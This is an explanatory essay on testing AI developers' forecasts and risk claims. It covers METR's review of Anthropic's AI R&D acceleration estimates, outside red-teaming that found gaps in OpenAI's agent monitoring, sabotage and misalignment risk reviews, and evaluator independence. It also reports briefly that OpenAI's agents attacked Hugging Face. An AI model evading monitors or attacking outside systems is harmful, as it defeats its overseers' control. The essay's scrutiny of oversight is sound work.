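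Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied the American graduates who should have been hit hardest. Their unemployment rate in the summer of 2026 was no higher than in earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't classed as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either. These findings don't contradict the payroll data, because a graduate who fails to get a traineeship and works in a café counts as employed, even though she has lost the first step of the career she trained for.

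Amodei's forecast can't be scored yet. The earliest date in his range has passed without the predicted effects, but the latest is more than three years away. The payroll data give a rough idea of how much faster employment would have to fall for the forecast to come true. Young people's employment in exposed jobs has fallen by about 3% a year. To reach half its November 2022 level by May 2030, it would have to fall by about 14% a year from June 2026. The present trend doesn't suggest such a steep fall, but models have improved faster than most forecasters expected, and employers may respond late. His warning that young people in office jobs would be affected has held up better than his estimate of how large the effect would be.

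### Who sets the pace?

Employment may be lagging because law firms change more slowly than AI models. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people and organisations, more than capability, will determine how fast AI affects society. They call AI transformative and expect its capability to keep improving quickly. They also see it pulling further ahead on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones.

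If they are right, developers have inside knowledge of the less important factor. Before a law firm replaces trainees with an AI model, it must work out who is liable for a bad clause, whether its insurer will agree, and whether clients will pay hourly fees for a minute's work, none of which the developer can learn from its test results.

Evidence from France offers some support for this view. In a Banque de France survey reported by Genre and Parpais (2026), 67% of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI at the start of 2026, but only 31% of those users, or about a fifth of all the firms, had seen productivity gains. The most common complaint, from 38% of firms, was a lack of uses for it. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French finance ministry's DG Trésor, gives modest adoption as one reason why nobody can yet determine AI's total effect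 on employment.

But some organisational changes are easy. A law firm can cancel next year's intake in a single meeting, even though it needs years to redesign how it trains lawyers. Slow institutional change may therefore protect existing staff better than graduates looking for work, which roughly matches the American payroll data. AI companies' revenue has also grown faster than forecasters expected, so at least some customers are adopting AI quickly.

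People inside and outside the industry differ mainly about what AI will be able to do in the future. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) reports surveys from August in which 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. The staff have better information about new models, but they also chose to work at a company built on the belief that AI will soon be very powerful. The apparent solution of a Millennium Prize problem a month later would support the staff's forecast if it holds up, though the comparison is inexact because mathematics has no Nobel Prize.

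In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would meet a much more demanding standard, outperforming 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, assuming this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The two surveys could both be right, since AI might make a great discovery decades before it can do every lawyer's job. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the institute's panel includes industry leaders as well as economists and policy researchers, so not all of its experts are disinterested. Its late dates also deserve some scepticism, because Todd found that both experts and superforecasters had recently underestimated AI progress.

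### Scoring a forecaster with a stake

Outsiders don't need to know a company's motives to test its forecasts. The usual tool is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a question with a yes-or-no answer it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a confident mistake scores 1. Somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

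Suppose the developer of the office model and an independent economist answer four questions before its release:

| Question | Developer | Economist | Outcome | Developer's score | Economist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it match juniors at contract review by December? | 95% | 60% | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| Will 1,000 law firms buy it within a year? | 90% | 60% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Will those firms cut trainee hiring by 10% within two years? | 10% | 40% | Yes | 0.81 | 0.36 |
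| Will their clients' fees fall by 10% within two years? | 80% | 30% | No | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Average | | | | 0.37 | 0.19 |

The developer's forecasts were almost perfect on capability and sales but worse than a coin toss on the two social questions, where they were too hopeful both times. A reader who looked only at its record on capability and sales would trust its social forecasts too much. Four questions are too few to rule out bad luck, but if the company's forecasts consistently erred in the same direction over forty questions, readers would know which way to adjust its next one.

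A developer also gets a worse expected score if it misreports what it believes. Suppose it privately thinks there is a 40% chance that trainee hiring will fall. If it says 40%, its expected score is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. If it says 10% to reassure legislators, its expected score rises to 0.4 × 0.9² + 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.33, which is worse. A company might accept a worse score if a reassuring forecast helped it to sell billions of dollars' worth of AI in the meantime, so scoring deters misreporting only if people remember the company's record. Outsiders should also choose the questions, or the company will answer the ones whose outcomes it can control.

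A forecast can't be given a Brier score without a probability, and without a deadline its outcome may never be settled. If Amodei had given his warning a 90% chance and nothing like it happened by May 2030, he would score 0.81. At 20% he would score 0.04 (lower is better), and readers in 2025 would have known that he thought it unlikely but worth preparing for. Mark Zuckerberg did give a date for his January 2025 prediction, quoted by Axios, that Meta and others would "probably" have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer", but the wording is vague enough that two people could examine the same model and disagree about whether he was right.

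Warnings are also hard to judge as forecasts because they may prevent what they predict. Amodei told Axios that he hoped to jolt governments and other companies into preparing. If Congress paid employers to keep trainees and they did, his forecast would fail because people had listened to it. He could allow for this by giving one probability if Congress acts and another if it doesn't, although only the forecast that matched what Congress did could be scored.

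Anthropic has already published material that could be used to test its forecasts. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company described how the American job market might change under three levels of AI disruption. The article's headline says the loss of white-collar jobs could happen within four years. If Anthropic gave each level a probability and there were an agreed statistic for white-collar jobs, economists could begin scoring the company in 2030.

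## What did outsiders find when they checked developers' risk assessments?

Nobody can check a forecast about office jobs in 2030 until then, but outsiders can check a company's judgment of its current models much sooner if the company shares its data. The most thorough check so far is of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read both the public version and a private one, and published its conclusions on November 5.

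### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published the risk report on August 14, and it covers the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The 186-page report considers four kinds of catastrophic risk. Anthropic raised its ratings for two of them, though neither went above "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One was the risk that a model doing important work acts against its developer's intentions, and the other concerned known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had discovered that the filters meant to block help with such weapons had been off in its contractors' chats for eleven months. It disclosed this lapse itself, which counts in its favour, but it was slow to notice.

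METR disagreed with Anthropic about a third risk, that AI will automate research and development (R&D), including the research that produces better AI. If each model speeds up work on the next, capabilities could grow faster than people can test them. Anthropic still rated this risk "low", but with less confidence than before, because its models were now scoring near the maximum on its best tests.

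Anthropic's safety framework contains an early-warning threshold for this risk. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect its models to be improving at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the speed-up came from AI's contribution rather than from extra computing power or some other input.

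It therefore mattered whether the speedup had reached a factor of two. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the unpublished version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the unpublished version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

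Anthropic's public sentence accurately stated its best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. Suppose the developer of the office model announced that the model did "not yet" do half of a junior lawyer's work, when its internal estimate was 49% and might be too low. A student choosing a career would want to know both the estimate and the uncertainty.

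METR published two documents in November. In the shorter one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning is supposed to come before serious danger. METR also concluded that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

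Anthropic did not hide the general trend, but readers in August lacked the specific number. In September Amodei cited AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI as a reason for the whole industry to slow down. In early November, Cotra reports, the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### How METR measured the acceleration

METR's longer document presents METR's own estimate. Its staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, with effort equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

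The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many tests. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It included models the company never released, and could date these by the day each became available to most employees. This matters because a model can be helping with research inside the company while the public still has access only to its predecessor.

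| What METR estimated | Recent rate of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment, including evidence the public can't see | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |

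At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Much of the wider range in the second row comes from varying the assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across the test tasks. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

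METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than competitors' models. Anthropic may also have improved unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make an ordinary pace look fast afterwards.

Most of the team, though not all, settled on a factor of about two for October 2026, relative to March 2024 to October 2025. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they are unlikely to have found one just because they were looking for it. All the estimates concern well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, so they are much weaker evidence about messy work, such as deciding which experiment to try next.

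The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its size. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's employees disagreed. One told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI's help they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

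Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. Researchers need computing power to run experiments as well as to train the finished model, and a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy them more of it. Tadepalli uses an equation in which

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

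If both inputs rise by the same factor, the extra computing power accounts for 45% of the effect on a logarithmic scale. Reducing METR's 80% by that share leaves 44%. The second condition of Anthropic's threshold separates AI's contribution from that of computing power, so the company could make this reduction and say that it had not crossed the threshold. One could instead credit AI with the whole effect, since on this account the company bought the computing power because AI had made it worth buying.

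Cotra, by contrast, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment, did not see the redacted evidence and speaks only for herself. She also estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must have become. A model's capability depends on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so the growth rates of the two add up. If methods used to supply half of the growth and computing power keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for the combined rate to double. Because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

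Better methods require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments follows its old trend, labour has to become more productive by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the figure to perhaps ten.

In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. If Tadepalli is right about the extra computing power, researchers could produce the same progress without being ten times faster.

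### What Anthropic took out

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information before METR published. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had removed a majority of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

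METR kept the right to tell readers where a redaction mattered to its conclusions. It published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The missing material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in training methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Readers can therefore compare the public models' scores with the trend, see how the estimate changes under other assumptions, and tell which conclusions depend on hidden evidence. But Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, rather than a lasting change of pace. The case for a lasting change depends on unreleased models that outsiders can't test. Even METR neither asked for nor received access to test them. Readers have even less evidence for judging the 80% figure, because METR's main reasons for it are redacted.

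Anthropic's explanation is believable. A competitor would want to know which research methods were working and where Anthropic expected to get stuck. Two weeks before it sold shares to the public, the company also let METR publish the more embarrassing conclusions, including that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration. If it had mainly wanted to protect its reputation, it would presumably have redacted those first. But the redactions that protect trade secrets also prevent anyone from finding a mistake in METR's reasoning, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

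Members of parliament could not get the unredacted version either. In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and technology, asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted version (White, 2026). She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

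Anthropic also controlled what METR looked at. It could decline individual requests for data, though METR still got more access than it expected. Midway through, according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so outsiders don't know whether the result would have reflected well on Anthropic. This is a bigger limit than the redactions, because METR could at least describe the kinds of evidence it had seen but had to leave out.

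### The right answer for weak reasons

METR's disagreement with Anthropic in August followed an earlier one on the same subject. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D as "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models. METR (2026) reviewed that assessment in May and agreed with the rating, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it.

Anthropic based part of its case on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which was apparently the reassuring answer.

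METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the company's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. A reader who checked only whether Anthropic's conclusion was right would have missed the weakness in its method, which could produce a wrong answer about a more capable model.

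METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, well before it automated research completely. The two organisations were arguing about this possibility six months after the February risk report. METR's criticism left the rating unchanged, but it was useful because it identified the gap in Anthropic's reasoning before the gap mattered much.

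### A clean confirmation

METR had fewer reservations about an earlier risk assessment. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a trial report on the risk of sabotage, meaning that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. The company called this risk very low but not negligible. METR's evaluators read both the redacted and unredacted drafts for their *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and agreed with that assessment.

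That exercise was also easier for the public to trust because an outside organization, METR, reviewed the passages that readers couldn't see. Anthropic gave METR and an internal review team all the text it had removed, and asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. It had removed some passages because they could help people misuse AI, and others because the commercial harm of publishing them outweighed the public benefit.

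The models of 2025 were much less capable than today's, so their estimated risk was further below any level that would have caused alarm. Competent assessors usually agree when the risk is far from that level. The confirmation is good evidence that Anthropic can assess a risk soundly and open its reasoning to criticism, but the test was easier than the one in August.

### OpenAI's monitoring

In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe their three-week attempt to find weaknesses in the internal system OpenAI uses to watch its AI agents for misbehaviour. Anyone who relies on the company's assurances about those agents needs this system to work. Rein works for METR and Kaufman for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them read its code and internal documents and interview about a dozen of its researchers and engineers.

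METR found several gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring system that an agent could have used to avoid detection. The exercise covered the system as it stood on or before July 21, when OpenAI was already widening its coverage, so the findings do not fairly describe the system now. OpenAI says it has since fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026), METR has not evaluated that statement, so the public has only OpenAI's word that the flaws are fixed.

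OpenAI probably didn't leave such gaps on purpose, since an agent that escapes monitoring endangers the company first. It had the staff, the code and a strong selfish reason to find them, yet two outsiders still found new ones in three weeks. Outside assessors can catch ordinary mistakes as well as correct biased judgments.

### Bias or an honest close call?

The August disagreement is harder to interpret because the number was close to two. Treating the confidence interval in METR's main analysis as a spread of probabilities gives very roughly a 40% chance that Anthropic's models were improving at least twice as fast as before, so an impartial person could defend either answer.

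METR and the safety framework also use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with an ordinary stretch from 2024 and 2025, while the framework's threshold is relative to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that fastest rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, progress at twice METR's baseline would be only about 1.7 times the framework's. METR's figure is also for October, so it doesn't establish where Anthropic stood in mid-July.

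A single close call therefore can't reveal bias, but a series could. If an unbiased company's close calls were coin tosses, nine or more out of ten would favor the company only about 1% of the time. So far there are two errors on automated R&D to compare, the miscounted survey answer in February and the understatement in August. Both seem to have made Anthropic's position look safer, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time. Its decision to raise two of its other ratings in August is some evidence against such a bias. Developers could make this comparison possible by publishing their central estimate and its range each time, instead of only which side of the threshold they think they are on.

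The companies also agreed to every one of these checks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the broadest, a pilot exercise on the risk of agents operating outside their developers' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but xAI did not. A developer with something serious to hide can decline, so the results probably make the industry as a whole look better than it is. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report without waiting for management, but it had not done so for the August report when Mowshowitz examined that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

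None of these checks concerned employment or politics. METR could compare Anthropic's public and private estimates of research speed because the company had written both down and had the underlying data. An assessor could likewise compare what the office model's developer had written internally about trainees with what it published. That would show whether the company had left out something it knew, but the assessor would need the law firms' hiring records to check whether the company was right.

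## Who should choose, pay and edit the outside assessor?

METR took no money from Anthropic for checking its August risk report. But Anthropic invited METR in, decided which requests for data to grant, and cut evidence from the published version. An outside assessor can lose its independence when the company it assesses chooses it, pays it, controls its access or edits its report, and a rule that prevents one of these may not prevent the others. The best experimental evidence on how choice and payment affect assessors comes from factories in western India.

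### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, many of the more polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the factory chose and paid. The formal safeguards were strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke a dishonest auditor's certificate. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost an estimated 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

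Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. For two years, about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, had their audits under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
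- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits reported a reading as within the legal limit when it was above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new rules, the rate of false passes was 80% lower, at about 6%. Some firms audited factories under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

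The factories then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest factories. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, which now had good reason to expect to be caught.

A simple inequality helps to explain why the old safeguards failed. An assessor gains by softening a report if

q × V > d × L

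where q is how much an honest report raises the chance of losing the client, V is the value of the client's future business, d is the chance that somebody detects the softening, and L is what the assessor would then lose.

Suppose a firm assessing the office model expects to earn $20 million from the model's developer over the next few years, and an honest, critical report would raise its chance of dismissal by 30 percentage points. That report would cost the firm $6 million on average. If there is only a 5% chance that anyone would notice a softened report, the penalty for softening it must exceed $120 million to give the firm a financial reason to be honest. If the developer can't dismiss the firm, honesty doesn't reduce its expected income, and any penalty with some chance of being imposed is enough.

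In Gujarat, losing the certificate was a serious penalty for an auditor, but the regulator thought the reports were useless and barely read them, so the chance of catching a false report (d) was close to zero. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund took away most of what they could gain by pleasing a factory. Repeat visits raised d, and paying auditors for accuracy raised what they would lose if caught (L).

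Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat visits, a factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor. Without assignment, an auditor that wanted to be hired again would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. An assigned auditor that was paid too little would still skimp on the work.

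An AI company's assessor would be harder to check this way. The engineering colleges could measure the same chimney with the same equipment, but no instrument measures the chance that a model will escape its developer's control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly. A second team could still repeat the tests of whether the office model invents figures, and could read the first team's evidence without knowing its verdict. But if the teams disagreed about a judgment as uncertain as METR's estimate of research speed, a third measurement would probably not settle it.

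### Rating agencies and financial auditors

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies of how this affects the grades. In one, Griffin and Tang examined an agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, the repackaged loans that played a large part in the 2008 financial crisis. The agency's internal surveillance team judged the obligations more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had better information than it sold, much as Anthropic's private risk report was more informative than its public one.

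Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake, as the inequality predicts when V is large.

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor had approved misleading accounts. The next year, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put the auditors of listed companies under a nonprofit overseer that decides who may audit and investigates and fines auditors. The Act also restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change auditors at regular intervals, but that proposal failed.

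These reforms raised the chance of detection and the penalty, and they removed some side business from V, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to require payment upfront, which makes it harder for a borrower to pay only for a grade it likes, but the borrower still chooses the agency. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. Compulsory rotation alone might not have achieved much either, because Gujarat already had it.

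### The evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. He compared them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and study how it trains its models as well as the finished products.

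On September 18, Anthropic named the first such evaluator: Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will test models and their safeguards and carry out alignment assessments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither exists yet.

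Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025 the companies formed a joint business group to sell Claude-based services, and Anthropic said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. If Faculty found a fault that delayed a new version of Claude, some of its colleagues at Accenture would have to wait for a product they want to use and sell. Accenture's V in the inequality therefore includes the whole relationship as well as the evaluation fee.

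METR followed on October 15. Six of its employees received Anthropic's equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

| | Accenture's Faculty | METR |
|---|---|---|
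| Who chose it | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays | Anthropic | Mostly donors, though AI companies supply free use of their models |
| Access | Comparable to an employee's | Comparable to an employee's, for six people |
| Publication | No settled standards when Anthropic announced the deal | METR publishes, but Anthropic can redact some sensitive findings |
| Other ties | Uses Claude and sells services based on it | Friendships, a shared building and overlapping donors |

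Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a very large firm with many other clients, so it may pass that test even while Anthropic pays it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a tougher test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. METR asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Most people would probably trust an assessment materially less if they learned that the assessor helps to sell the product.

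Accenture knows a good deal about how businesses use AI, which METR mostly doesn't study. Accenture's consultants could find out how the office model affects a law firm's trainees. However, the tasks Anthropic announced for Faculty don't include employment, and a firm that advises companies on adopting AI would have reasons to prefer a reassuring answer.

### Who controls the report

Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. On October 13 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the talks. The companies kept asking for strict control until at least October 5, according to Stan's (2026) summary, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish,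 Reuters says*. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

Anthropic replied that the account did not apply to all its work. It said that evaluators with a track record at the company chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish, while newcomers needed its approval for their reports until they were familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It said it normally removes only confidential details, and that evaluators may tell readers about any large cuts.

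METR's disclosures show that Anthropic had recently held more power under its contracts than this reply suggests. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). A week after the Reuters report, METR published a review of the August risk report's section on misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. METR had agreed to those terms before the October announcement and expected different terms for later work.

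Anthropic redacted nothing from the misalignment review, and METR changed none of its conclusions. So Anthropic's reply fairly described how it had behaved, but not what the contract allowed. The contract's terms matter because an evaluator that knows the client can veto a report may write a milder one, and then the client never has to use the veto. By November 5 the terms had improved, and Anthropic could redact only non-public information under its agreement with METR.

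The companies' worry about trade secrets is reasonable. Someone who spends three months inside Anthropic learns which experiments failed, and can't forget that after moving to OpenAI. A fact can also be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, as Reuters notes. To explain how well the office model's developer can catch the model hiding a mistake, an evaluator may have to describe a monitoring method that took the company a year to build.

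An outside assessor gives thieves another possible route to a company's confidential information. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that no sensitive information leaked, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. Before the attacks, METR already sorted information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved knew about an unreleased model, and they referred to it by a codename (METR, 2026).

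The companies and evaluators have discussed two further protections. Company staff could watch the evaluators, but an engineer who wants to report a problem may not do so in front of a colleague. The companies could also bar people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but it would make comparisons between companies harder. If the ban covered the whole evaluating organisation and not just individual staff, it could also make the evaluator more dependent on a single client, raising V.

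Secrecy can also harm safety. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argues that public reports are the main way AI companies learn about one another's safety methods, because sharing them privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Some details that Anthropic wants to keep from other developers could help them make their models safer. A good redaction rule would treat such details differently from methods that mainly make models more capable, though the two will often overlap.

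### How independent is METR?

The harshest critic of the arrangement is the blogger SE Gyges, whose essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) concludes that METR is not. The essay appeared a month before METR's staff moved in, and it makes five main complaints.

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that these ties would disqualify a financial auditor. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models, and Gyges values these in the millions of dollars. Gyges also says that some of METR's past and present funding leads back to investors in Anthropic. METR has no legal power and stays only as long as Anthropic wants it there.

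METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does use "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. An evaluator needs free access to test a model, but tokens for its other research are a subsidy that the company could withdraw. METR could reduce this dependence by paying for the tokens it uses in other research, or it could at least publish their value. It can probably afford to pay, since METR's *Updates* report about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months in 2026.

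The indirect links are harder to establish. Gyges writes that investors in Anthropic are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder of work on AI. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The charity, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the Alignment Research Center. METR began at the center and became independent in 2023, according to METR's records.

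Gyges also says that $10 million of METR's recent money came from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that the charity always meant the money for METR but concedes that this can't be proved. METR's public list of funders includes the Audacious Project, Pew, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK government's AI Security Institute. RAND and Coefficient Giving aren't on the list, but it ends with "many others", so their absence doesn't disprove the claim. METR could settle the question by publishing every large grant with its original source.

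Many other evaluators have similar connections. Bak-Coleman examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that published an open letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". He finds that many of them share donors and hire from AI companies or from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has long worried about AI. The head of one member, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. METR lists Longview's pooled funds among its own funders.

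Redwood Research, which supplied one of the two people who tested OpenAI's monitoring, relies on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) says in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of such philanthropy depended on AI companies going public. If so, some evaluators will have richer donors when the companies they evaluate do well on the stock market. But a single critical report would hardly change those donors' wealth, and many of them presumably give because they want somebody to find the dangers.

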